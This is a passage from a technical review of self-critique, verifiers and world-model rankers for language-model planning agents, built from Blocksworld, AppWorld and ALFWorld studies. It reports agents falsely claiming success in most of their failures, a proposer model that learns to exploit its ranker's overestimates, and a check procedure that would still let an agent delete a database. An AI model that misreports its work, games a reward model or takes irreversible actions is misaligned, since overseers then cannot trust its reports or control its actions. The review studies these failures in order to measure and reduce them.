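Two independent critics that each accept 30% of wrong plans would both accept 9% of them. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read the judgments of 15 open models from their activations. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' judgments was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. With those correlations, both critics would accept 16.6% of wrong plans if they came from the same family and 14.5% if they came from different families. If the loop requires both to approve, and each independently accepts 90% of correct plans, adding a second critic from the same family would raise the share of accepted plans that are correct from 67% to 77%. Choosing the second critic from a different family would raise it only slightly more, to 79%.

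Their measurements are consistent with this. With that type of probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed-family pairs. With another type, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, because here both models judged fixed statements that neither had written. A critic from another family may still be less likely to accept the planner's own mistakes.

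A second model's capability can matter more than its origin. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems after reading another model's worked solutions. Mistral's solutions cut Llama 3.2's accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%, while Llama's solutions raised Mistral's from 34.6% to 85.2%. The second model supplied solutions rather than critiques, but trusting a poor critique could likewise make a planner's choices worse.

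Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. A developer could test a critic this way by asking separately whether the hand is empty after step 2 and whether it is holding a block. But if two critics both answer that the hand is empty and that it is not holding a block, their answers are consistent even if it is holding one. Only a check against the actual state, or against rules known to be correct, would reveal that mistake.

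## What happened when language models critiqued their own plans

Researchers first tested self-critique on plans in 2023, using GPT-4. Valmeekam and colleagues had the model critique and revise its plans for 100 Blocksworld problems, with up to 15 rounds for each. GPT-4's first plan was correct on 40 problems, and its final plan was correct on 55. When the sound verifier VAL replaced GPT-4 as the critic, the final plan was correct on 88.

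They blamed the gap on false acceptances, because GPT-4 had accepted 38 of the 45 wrong plans that the loop ended with. That rate, 84%, exaggerates how lenient the critic was. The loop stops as soon as the critic accepts a plan, so a wrong final plan is nearly always an accepted one, however many plans the critic rejected earlier. The share of accepted final plans that were correct is more useful to a user, and it was 59% (54 of 92).

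Valmeekam and colleagues also suspected that part of the gain came from the extra attempts rather than the critic. The previous section showed that extra attempts can't help by themselves if they are no better than the first. In this case, the later attempts may have been better or worse, because each new prompt contained the earlier plans and critiques.

### Second thoughts about right answers

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) tested self-correction on questions rather than plans. GPT-4 answered school maths problems, reviewed its answers, and then answered again with the review in its prompt. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Reitich later reanalysed the first round. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

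Earlier papers had reported gains on the same tests because their software stopped the loop once the answer matched the answer key. When Huang and colleagues also used the key, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on the maths problems and GPT-3.5 to 89.7% on the multiple-choice questions. Using the key stops a model from changing a right answer and also reveals when an answer is wrong. Stechly and colleagues point out that anyone can solve a question with n options after at most n − 1 corrections by never repeating an answer.

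Other reported gains came from a weak first prompt. In an earlier paper, self-correction raised the score on a test of writing under set constraints from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Four puzzles with exact answers

Stechly and colleagues returned to tasks that a program can check. They gave GPT-4 100 problems in each of four domains, again with up to 15 rounds. Two of the domains were graph colouring and Blocksworld, described above. The third was Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and the fourth was Blocksworld with misleading names for its actions and facts.

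The table compares a single attempt by GPT-4 with self-critique and with two uses of a sound verifier. In one, the verifier reported the first error in each answer to GPT-4. In the other, GPT-4 got the same prompt up to 25 times, with no feedback and no record of its earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer. The last two columns give GPT-4's error rates as a critic, which the researchers measured separately.

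| Domain | One attempt | Self-critique | Verifier names first error | Verifier, 25 fresh tries | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Renamed Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

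Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld. In renamed Blocksworld and the graph colouring described earlier, the critic rejected nearly all the correct answers. Its most common mistake with graphs was to treat two points of the same colour as linked when they were not. In Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

Fresh attempts did at least as well as detailed feedback in three domains, and kept about two thirds of the gain in Blocksworld. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of a critique matters little as long as the verdict is sound. Their Blocksworld results don't fit this well, since GPT-4 reached 60% accuracy when the verifier's feedback was only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when the feedback also included the first error.

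GPT-4 could not supply that kind of feedback itself. Forty of its own plans contained an impossible action. As the critic, it rejected 25 of them, but it never correctly named both the first action that failed and the missing precondition. The planner therefore had to revise its plans using wrong explanations.

### Predicted and observed accuracy

The error rates make it possible to check the acceptance formula from the previous section against a real loop, a comparison that Stechly and colleagues did not make. In Blocksworld, GPT-4's first plan was correct 40% of the time (p = 0.4). As critic it accepted 84.5% of correct plans (a = 0.845) and 18.6% of wrong ones (b = 0.186). If every try were independent, the share of correct plans at the end would be

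0.4 × 0.845 / (0.4 × 0.845 + 0.6 × 0.186) ≈ 75%.

The loop reached 55%. With 100 problems, chance could move that result by about 10 points in either direction, which is too little to explain the gap.

One cause is that the error rates came from a different set of plans. The researchers tested the critic on 500 plans, of which GPT-4 had written only 100. Another 100 were random sequences of actions, and the critic rejected every one. A planner rarely produces anything so easy to reject. On the plans GPT-4 had written, the critic accepted 53 of 55 correct ones and 17 of 45 wrong ones. Using these rates lowers the prediction to 63%.

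Even this figure is uncertain, because the published counts disagree. The breakdown by type of plan adds up to 49 false acceptances, while the total elsewhere in the paper is 64. If the missing 15 were all for GPT-4's own plans, the prediction would be 47%.

The tries were also not independent. A planner with a 40% chance on every try would almost certainly solve every problem within 25 tries, but GPT-4 solved only 72%. If GPT-4 could never solve the other 28%, the critic would eventually accept a wrong plan on those problems. On the rest, GPT-4 would have a 56% chance per try, which by the formula gives the loop a 76% chance of ending with a correct plan. The predicted success rate across all problems is then 76% of 72%, or 55%, which matches the result.

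| Assumptions | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Critic's error rates on all 500 test plans, independent tries | 75% |
| Critic's error rates on GPT-4's own plans, independent tries | 63% |
| The same rates, and 28% of problems that GPT-4 never solves | 55% |

The exact match is partly luck, given the size of the sample. The formula also fails badly for a second critic that Stechly and colleagues tried, which had to reason step by step before giving its verdict. In Blocksworld, this critic accepted only 26 of 345 wrong plans, though it rejected 37 of 155 correct ones. With those error rates, the formula predicts that the loop would solve 87% of the problems, or 67% if GPT-4 never solves 28% of them, but the loop solved only 53%.

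The researchers suggest that misleading critiques steer the planner away from correct answers, and that a critic that rejects more correct plans gives the planner more chances to replace a correct plan with a wrong one. They did not publish the second critic's error rates on GPT-4's own plans, so it may also have been less accurate on them. In Game of 24, step-by-step reasoning raised the loop's accuracy from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% that GPT-4 achieved with a sound verifier.

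The same data provide a small test of premise 4, that a critic repeats its own planner's mistakes. GPT-4 accepted 15 of the 40 plans (38%) in which it had written an impossible action itself, and 30 of 100 plans (30%) that the researchers had built to contain one. It was poor at spotting impossible actions in both sets, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

### A critic that writes out the state

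Bohnet and colleagues obtained much better results with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. They argue that planning suits self-critique better than maths questions do, because a plan can be checked against explicit rules. On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini's first plans were correct 49.8% of the time. Self-critique raised this to 85.5% with one verdict per round and to 89.3% with a vote among five. With VAL as the critic, the loop reached 91.5%, so self-critique with a single verdict achieved most of the gain possible with a perfect checker.

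The method also worked in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 93.2%, compared with 95.0% with a perfect checker. On harder Logistics problems, accuracy rose from 18.9% to 32.8%, and it reached only 38.8% with a perfect checker.

These gains may be partly due to the planner's prompt. It told the model to write only the plan, so the critique was the model's first chance to reason in writing. In a small domain called Movie, self-critique raised accuracy from 3.8% to 100%, but other researchers had already reached 100% there by letting a model reason before it planned. Huang and colleagues had found the same problem, a weak starting point, in earlier work.

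In an ablation, the researchers removed parts of the critic's instructions one after another, which helps separate the effect of checking from that of reasoning in general. The full instructions contained the checking procedure described earlier. The researchers ran each version on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, where about 56% of first plans were correct. Each problem takes at least two model calls, one to plan and one to critique.

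| The critic's instructions | Final accuracy | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of Blocksworld, check preconditions, write out each state | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| The same, without the rules | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Verify each action, without the rules or the procedure | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Verify the plan by reasoning step by step | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The last critic had no limit on the length of its reasoning, but its loop produced plans hardly better than the first ones. Extra reasoning therefore can't account for most of the gain. The critic became useful when its instructions made it predict what each action would do. This is strong evidence for premise 3, that judging a plan requires such predictions, and it counts against premise 2, that models make them unreliably.

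The weaker critics must have failed by accepting most plans, including wrong ones, because a loop that averages 3.4 calls usually ends after one or two plans.

Removing the rules alone lowered the score by only five points. Blocksworld is a standard textbook example, so Gemini could probably recall the rules from its training. A critic could not do the same for a company's internal software that it was never trained on.

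### Where the method still failed

Most of the remaining errors were false acceptances. The critic rarely rejected a correct plan, but each false acceptance ends the loop, so these errors accumulate from round to round. On problems with up to seven blocks, the planner reached 92.7% with a perfect checker, about 13 points more than with a single verdict from the critic. Using five votes from the critic closed some of this gap.

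In renamed Blocksworld, Gemini's accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 37.8% with self-critique. A perfect checker in place of Gemini's own critiques did no better (37.3%), so errors in the critiques weren't what limited accuracy. Gemini could recognise a bad plan under the strange names but often couldn't write a good one. GPT-4 had failed at both, and as a critic it rejected 97% of the correct plans.

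Model size also mattered. On the smaller Blocksworld problems, the same method raised GPT-4o's score from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2, an open model with 27 billion parameters, improved modestly in Logistics but not in Blocksworld.

### Why the two teams got different results

Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini with the critique prompts that Stechly and colleagues had written for GPT-4, which makes the two sets of results easier to compare. The table shows accuracy on the Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, stated in English or in PDDL.

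| Problem and critique prompt | Without critique | With critique |
|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| English, step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL, step-by-step reasoning | 39.2% | 65.0% |

With the plain prompts, Gemini gained less from self-critique than GPT-4 had. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how each team set up the loop rather than from the models. Bohnet and colleagues used PDDL, put 16 solved examples in the planner's prompt and told the critic exactly how to check each action. Anyone using the method could make all of these changes.

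But step-by-step reasoning added 18 points to Gemini's final accuracy in PDDL, whereas it had added nothing to GPT-4's in English. Using PDDL instead of English roughly doubled Gemini's score even before any critique, which is surprising for a model that learned mostly from ordinary text. A critic's accuracy can evidently depend on how the same problem is written.

The 2023 results were sound measurements of GPT-4 with those prompts, but they did not justify concluding that language models in general can't usefully check their own plans.

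### Newer models with the rules in the prompt

By 2025, the best models judged short plans almost perfectly. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 whether plans from PlanBench were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time. Most of its errors came from rejecting valid plans, which it did about a third of the time. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, even with its reasoning effort set to low.

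A critic with GPT-5's error rates would remove nearly all the wrong plans in a loop like the one from 2023. However, those error rates come from plans that GPT-5 had not written, and strong planners may make subtler mistakes than the benchmark contains. PlanBench's problems are also small. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro fails on about a third of much larger tasks, where a critic may have to follow hundreds of actions.

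Self-critique of answers has also become more useful on problems with explicit rules. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logical formulas and asked them to set each variable to true or false so that the formula held. A model can check its answer by working through it, as it can with a Blocksworld plan. After one revision, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

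The gains were smaller and less consistent elsewhere. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues found that models gained most on the subtasks of one reasoning test whose answers were easiest to verify, as rated by two other language models.

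*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar split among 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, but for only 10 of 28 on school maths problems. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, corrected 27 wrong maths answers and made 31 correct ones wrong. It had started with 1,220 of 1,319 right, so it had many more answers to spoil than to correct. The test also cut off about half of its first attempts at reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do if it could reason for longer.

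The wording of the revision prompt also affected accuracy. Zhang tried five prompts on the passage questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. Prompts that more strongly encouraged the model to change its answer spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. A prompt that tells a critic to find the fault in a plan could similarly make a sound plan worse.

### When the agent has to find out the facts

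The experiments described so far put everything the critic needed into the prompt. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), agents had to look up the rules and the current state themselves. They could do so at any time, but a single impossible action ended the attempt. In one version, a critic using the same model reviewed each action before the agent took it.

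The critic didn't help any of the four models. Impossible actions ended 66% of attempts with it and 67% without it. The critic also used up the agent's limited moves, so 15% of attempts ran out, compared with 0.6% without it. The best of the four, GPT-4o, succeeded on 35% of tasks with the critic and 40% without it.

The critic read only what the agent had already seen, and the agents checked the current state before only 7% of their actions. If the agent had lost track of a fact, the critic had to reconstruct it from the same incomplete record. The four models were also older and had no training for long reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. Still, GPT-4o gained 21 points from self-critique in the DeepMind experiments, where its prompt contained all the facts and a procedure for checking them.

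Agents also misjudge work they have already done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents in AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. Agents designed to report when they had finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Language models that judged the agents' records tended to accept the confident closing message, which is consistent with the earlier argument about confident plans.

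Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, report a small pilot study in which the measure of success was not in anything the agent could read. An agent repeatedly changed a product, and simulated users responded to each change. The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 rounds, but the users' response stayed the same or got worse in 56% of them. A stronger judge read the whole product and every change, but 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

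The same judge made no false acceptances on a second task, where the text itself showed whether a change had succeeded. On the first task, the judge could not determine from the text how the users would react. The study was preliminary and covered only these two tasks, but the contrast suggests that the judge lacked information more than ability.

An agent can look up some missing facts before it acts. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure for this on AppWorld in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*. Before any action that would change something, the model predicts what the action will achieve and lists specific ways the prediction could be wrong. It looks for evidence only after making this list, using commands that read data without changing it. For example, if the agent is about to split a restaurant bill among everyone on the invitation,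 it might suspect that somebody cancelled and search the messages.

On AppWorld's hardest tasks, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, from 58.4% to 84.7%. A rival method that also reads the environment, but looks for evidence that an action is right, reached 63.5% in the same tests. As in the DeepMind ablation, the critic did much better when it had to make a specific prediction. But this is no longer pure self-critique, because the agent gathers new observations along the way, and part of the gain comes from them.

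The procedure also doesn't block an action, even an irreversible one, when the agent can neither confirm nor dismiss a suspicion about it by reading data. An agent that found a backup file but was still unsure whether the backup could be restored would delete the database anyway.

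## Ranking plans by their predicted outcomes

A critic can also compare several plans instead of accepting or rejecting them one at a time. The planner proposes several actions, a world model predicts the result of each, a ranker scores the results, and the agent carries out the action with the best score. LeCun's proposed agent works this way with learned representations of states, while the systems below mostly predict states in words. Ranking always selects an action, even when every candidate is bad, whereas a critic that can reject plans may end up accepting none.

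### Tree search over imagined states

An early system of this kind is Reasoning via Planning, or RAP, which Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) described in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. One language model proposes the actions and, given a different prompt, predicts the state that follows each of them. The predictions feed into Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programs for chess and Go also use. Each node of the tree is a state and each branch is an action. The search repeats four phases:

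1. Selection: starting from the initial state, the program follows the most promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: the model proposes several actions from there and predicts the state after each one.
3. Simulation: the program continues from a new state, always taking the action with the best immediate reward, until the predicted state meets the goal or the path gets too long.
4. Back-propagation: the program uses the rewards along the path to update Q, its estimate of the future reward from each action.

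In the selection phase, the program takes the action a in state s with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)).

N(s) is the number of visits to the state so far, N(s, a) is the number of visits to the state that a leads to, and w sets how much the program explores. Suppose w is 1 and the program has visited a state ten times. It took one action eight times, with a Q of 0.6, and another twice, with a Q of 0.4. The formula gives 1.14 for the first and 1.47 for the second, so the program tries the second again, even though its Q is lower. After 10 or 20 rounds, the program returns the path with the highest reward.

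Hao and colleagues tested RAP on 201 Blocksworld problems with LLaMA-33B, an open model from 2023. When the model wrote its plans directly, it solved 2% of the problems that need four actions and none of those that need six. With 20 rounds of search, it solved 88% of the four-action problems and 42% of the six-action ones. With search, it averaged 64% over all the problems, compared with about 48% for GPT-4 writing plans directly.

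Unlike the direct attempts, the search had help from a program that used the rules of Blocksworld to list the legal actions in each predicted state. An illegal move could therefore enter a plan only if the model had predicted the state incorrectly. One of the two rewards came from comparing the predicted state with the goal, and the other was the probability that the model gave to the action.

To find out which rewards mattered, the researchers switched them on and off:

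| Rewards used to rank actions | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Model's own verdict on whether the step is correct | 14% |
| Match between predicted state and goal | 21% |
| Probability of the action | 46% |
| Probability and match with goal | 88% |
| All three | 91% |

The model's own evaluation was the weakest of the three rewards and added only three points to the other two. But the 88% result shows that an early open model, given the rules and some worked examples, could predict Blocksworld states well enough to plan with them. The ranking relied mostly on simply comparing those states with the goal.

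On school maths problems, no program could list the legal steps or recognise the goal, and search improved accuracy much less. RAP answered 48.6% of the questions correctly after ten rounds, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote among ten ordinary answers.

### Looking one click ahead

Web pages lack both of these aids, and some clicks can't be undone. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, a system for choosing actions on web pages. At each step, GPT-4o proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones. A world model, either GPT-4o or a smaller model, describes in a few sentences how each remaining action would change the page. GPT-4o then rates each predicted result several times as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the software averages the ratings. The agent takes the action with the highest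 average and repeats the process on the real page that follows.

In one example, the agent is shopping for a disk and can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a search box. WebDreamer predicts the page each action would lead to, gives "Electronics" the top score of 0.8 and clicks it.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on one test with copies of websites and two with real ones.

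| Method | VisualWebArena (copies) | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o predicts | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B predicts | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer, the same Qwen model trained on web pages | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Search by trying actions on the site | 26.2 | – | – |

GPT-4o's predictions helped on all three tests, though the tests were small and the gain on Mind2Web-Live was five more tasks out of 104. The small Qwen model's predictions helped on only one test until the researchers trained it on 3.1 million recorded web actions.

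Trying actions on the site worked slightly better than predicting their outcomes, but it took about four times as long as WebDreamer. It also required the researchers to reset the site after each mistake, which isn't possible with a real online shop.

To test whether the predictions mattered, Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the candidate actions directly, without imagining their results. This worked only a little better than no lookahead. The result supports premise 3, that judging an action requires predicting what it will do.

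WebDreamer did best when it imagined one step ahead, and its advantage shrank with two or three. To imagine a second step, the model has to invent an action on an imagined page, and it tends to choose a helpful one even if that page has no button for it. All the candidates then seem to lead to good outcomes, so the ranker has little basis for choosing between them. According to the survey of text world models by Li and colleagues, WebDreamer's short descriptions of what changes also degrade faster over longer rollouts than predictions of whole pages do.

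### What a predicted state is worth

WebDreamer asks a language model how promising a page looks. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, from November 2026, replaces that impression with an estimate learned from experience. A small network, V, learns from real episodes how often the agent goes on to succeed from each kind of state. If the world model predicts that action a leads to the state ŝ, the value of the action is

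q(a) = 1 if the predicted observation reports that the task is complete,
q(a) = 0 if it reports that the task has ended in failure,
q(a) = V(ŝ) otherwise.

V estimates the chance that this particular agent will finish the task, so a good first step can get a low value if the agent usually fails later.

The researchers tried this on 274 household tasks in ALFWorld, using a model with four billion parameters. At each step the agent proposed four actions, and they compared ways of choosing among them:

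| Basis for choosing among the four actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Most frequent proposal | 56.9% |
| Value of states predicted by an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Value of states predicted by a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Value of the real next states | 70.4% |

The trained world model therefore delivered about 70% of the gain available from seeing the real results. It exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects.

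The ranking itself was less accurate than these gains suggest. Among pairs of actions with different estimated chances of success, V put only 57% in the right order, even when it was given the real next states. Most of the differences between V's scores for the two actions were tiny. In the quarter of pairs with the largest differences, it was right 71% of the time. V also correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action led to success in all three trials and the other in none. A ranker can apparently be useful even if it is close to guessing on most comparisons, as long as it is right when the choice of action strongly affects success.

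### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A plan can score well because it is good or because the model overrates it, and the plan with the highest score usually got there for both reasons. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem the optimizer's curse and showed that the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average.

Take ten plans whose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ranker predicts each value with an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1, and both follow a bell curve. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of ten draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.54, so

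winner's predicted value = 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.2.

True values and errors vary equally, so on average half of a high score comes from the plan's true value and half from error. The winner's true value is about 1.1, half its score. A perfect ranker would have picked a plan worth 1.54, and a random choice would be worth 0, so the ranker is still well worth using.

A critic that checks one plan at a time also overestimates the plans it accepts. If it accepts any plan with a predicted value above 0, the accepted plans have an average predicted value of 1.13 and an average true value of 0.56. This overestimate is about half as large as with ten ranked plans, because a plan needs a smaller error in its favor to score above 0 than to rank first of ten.

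The optimizer's curse is worst when the options are nearly equal. In Smith and Winkler's example, three options have the same true value and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so the best-looking option is overrated by 0.85 on average. For options whose true values are one unit apart, Smith and Winkler's corrected figures (2007) show an overestimate of 0.54, and the ranker picks the best option 73% of the time. When the values are two units apart, the overestimate falls to 0.21 and the ranker picks the best option 92% of the time.

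### More candidates and longer rollouts

Adding candidates makes the winner better, but it also makes the overestimate larger:

| Number of plans | Winner's predicted value | Winner's true value | With a perfect ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Real agents also did better with more candidates in AppWorld experiments by Li and colleagues. With a simulator that could look up facts before predicting, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 33% of the hardest tasks with one simulated attempt, 45% with the best of four, and 64% with the best of 16. The rate rose only from 2% to 9% when the simulator had to predict from a fixed prompt.

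The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve, but a world model may instead be badly wrong about a few plans. Suppose a flaw in the model makes it predict a value of 10 for one plan in 100, when the true value is −3. Ten candidates include such a plan about 10% of the time, which lowers the average true value of the top-ranked plan from 1.1 to 0.7. With 100 candidates, the chance rises to 63% and the average falls to about −1.3, so the agent would do better to pick at random.

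Longer rollouts also add error. If each predicted step adds an independent error of the same size, the top-ranked of ten four-step rollouts has a predicted value of 3.4 and a true value of 0.7. It looks better than the top-ranked one-step rollout but is worse. But some faults appear only after several steps, as when a Blocksworld plan puts A on C and later needs C to be clear. The best length depends on whether the extra steps reveal enough to outweigh the error they add, and for WebDreamer they did not.

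Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the average before comparing plans, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates. When all the estimates are equally reliable, this corrects the winner's score but doesn't change which plan wins. When some are less reliable than others, the winner can change. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted value of 1.5 with a typical error of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted value of 2 with a typical error of 2. After the adjustment they are worth 1.2 and 0.4, so the familiar plan wins. The difficulty is that the adjustment requires an estimate of how large the ranker's errors are.

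### When the planner learns to please the ranker

Training a planner on a ranker's scores has the same effect as choosing from a very large number of plans. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the result of such training, using a language model that proposes changes to how other models are trained. Testing a proposal can take tens of GPU-hours, so they had GPT-6 Sol predict each proposal's benefit from the records of 100 real experiments and used the predictions as rewards.

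Early in the proposer model's training, GPT-6 Sol ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly. By the end, it ranked only 37% correctly, which is worse than chance. The proposer had learned to make proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. For example, GPT-6 Sol predicted that one change to a training method would help, but it did harm. By the middle of training, the proposer was suggesting that kind of change in 79% of cases for the model concerned, up from 30%.

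The researchers largely prevented this by stopping several times to run the proposals with the highest predicted benefit and adding the real results to the records. Final accuracy was 61%, and the proposer dropped the harmful change. When they ran random proposals instead, the average real benefit of the final proposals was more than a third lower. Overestimates are concentrated among the proposals with the highest predicted benefit, so a limited number of real tests finds the most overestimates there.

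### Agents with a perfect simulator

If wrong predictions were the only obstacle, an agent with perfect ones should do much better. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models that can process images. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole, find their way around rooms, control a robot arm and solve Sokoban puzzles. Before any move, an agent could choose to try an action in an exact copy of its environment and see the result.

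| Model | Success without the copy | Success with the copy | Tasks in which it used the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

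Six of the nine models did worse with the copy. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, and their average gain was small enough that it could be chance, although GPT-5 rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake. Llama 4 Maverick used the copy in almost every task and lost the most. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered performance further in all four kinds of task.

The models simulated even less often on a separate set of questions about pictures, where the simulator was a video generator instead of an exact copy. Five of the nine models used it on fewer than 1% of the questions, and GPT-5 never used it.

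Qian and colleagues examined individual cases, with GPT-4o's help, to see what had gone wrong. Some agents simulated the same moves repeatedly without acting. Others misread the result, or kept to their original idea after the simulation contradicted it. Agents often tested a single guess instead of comparing alternatives. Agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, but this could be because they simulated more on hard tasks.

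The test's design may explain some of the losses. Each simulated action used one of the agent's limited turns, so an agent that simulated many actions had fewer turns left for real ones. The models were also from 2024 and 2025, and the study did not include Claude or Gemini.

Still, success rose by 13.5 points in the ALFWorld experiment, where the agent could also draw on the real result of each candidate action. But there, a program tried every distinct candidate at every step, a trained network scored the results, and the agent took the highest-scoring action. In Qian and colleagues' test, the language model had to decide when to simulate, what to try and how to interpret the result. A good critic therefore needs both good predictions and a reliable way of using them, which developers can either program or train.

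### Training agents on simulated outcomes

Qian and colleagues recommend training that rewards simulating when it helps and penalizes it when it is needless. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* describes several 2026 methods that use simulated outcomes in training. In ProAct, an agent learns by comparing actions whose values come from rollouts in a simulator. In Internalizing the Future, the agent learns from a stronger model's written forecasts and states its confidence in an imagined plan before acting. Training then adjusts that confidence to match how often such plans succeed.

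The paper's own method, WM-PPO, uses the values q(a) to train the agent. During training, the agent proposes four actions at each step and carries out the first. The world model predicts the results of all the distinct proposals, and training makes the agent more likely to choose the one with the highest value. To guard against overrated actions, the software regularly replays part of an episode, tries a different action and compares the real outcomes. Preferences count for more in training if past preferences of similar strength were right.

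One ScienceWorld task asks the agent to focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. The agent can focus on air, but it can't move air into the box. The value networks from three training runs estimated a 3% to 34% chance of success after focusing on air, and a 54% to 80% chance after walking to the hallway. In real trials, the agent succeeded in none of 24 attempts after focusing on air and in 19 of 24 after walking to the hallway.

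WM-PPO reached a success rate of 87.5% on ALFWorld and 52.9% on ScienceWorld, compared with 63.5% and 39.3% for standard reinforcement learning that took a similar number of real steps. Other improvements to the standard method did almost as well on ALFWorld without a world model, but the best of them reached only 46.5% on ScienceWorld. WM-PPO also used about three times as much computing power.

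The method depended on keeping the world model up to date. In a run where updates stopped, the agent reached 38.7% on ScienceWorld, no better than without a world model. Late in that run, even the ranker's strongest preferences matched the real outcomes 53–64% of the time, compared with 88–93% when the world model kept learning.

After training, the agent plans better and acts without the world model or the value network. Choosing each action therefore takes less compute, but nothing predicts an action's outcome and scores it before the agent acts, so an agent about to delete a database would still need a separate check.

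## Checks from outside the model and trained critics

Sometimes a program, rather than a language model, can check an agent's plan. Where no such program exists, a language model may be able to write one. Developers can also train a model to judge its own work better.

### Surrounding the planner with critics

Kambhampati's group calls its version of an outside check LLM-Modulo. In their 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues describe a loop with five steps:

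1. The language model receives the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Translators, which can be language models too, rewrite the plan in the form each critic needs, such as PDDL or a timetable.
3. A set of critics tests the plan. Hard critics check whether it is correct, for example whether preconditions hold and resources suffice. Soft critics judge things like style and the user's preferences.
4. If every hard critic approves, the system returns the plan.
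5. Otherwise, a controller combines the critics' objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

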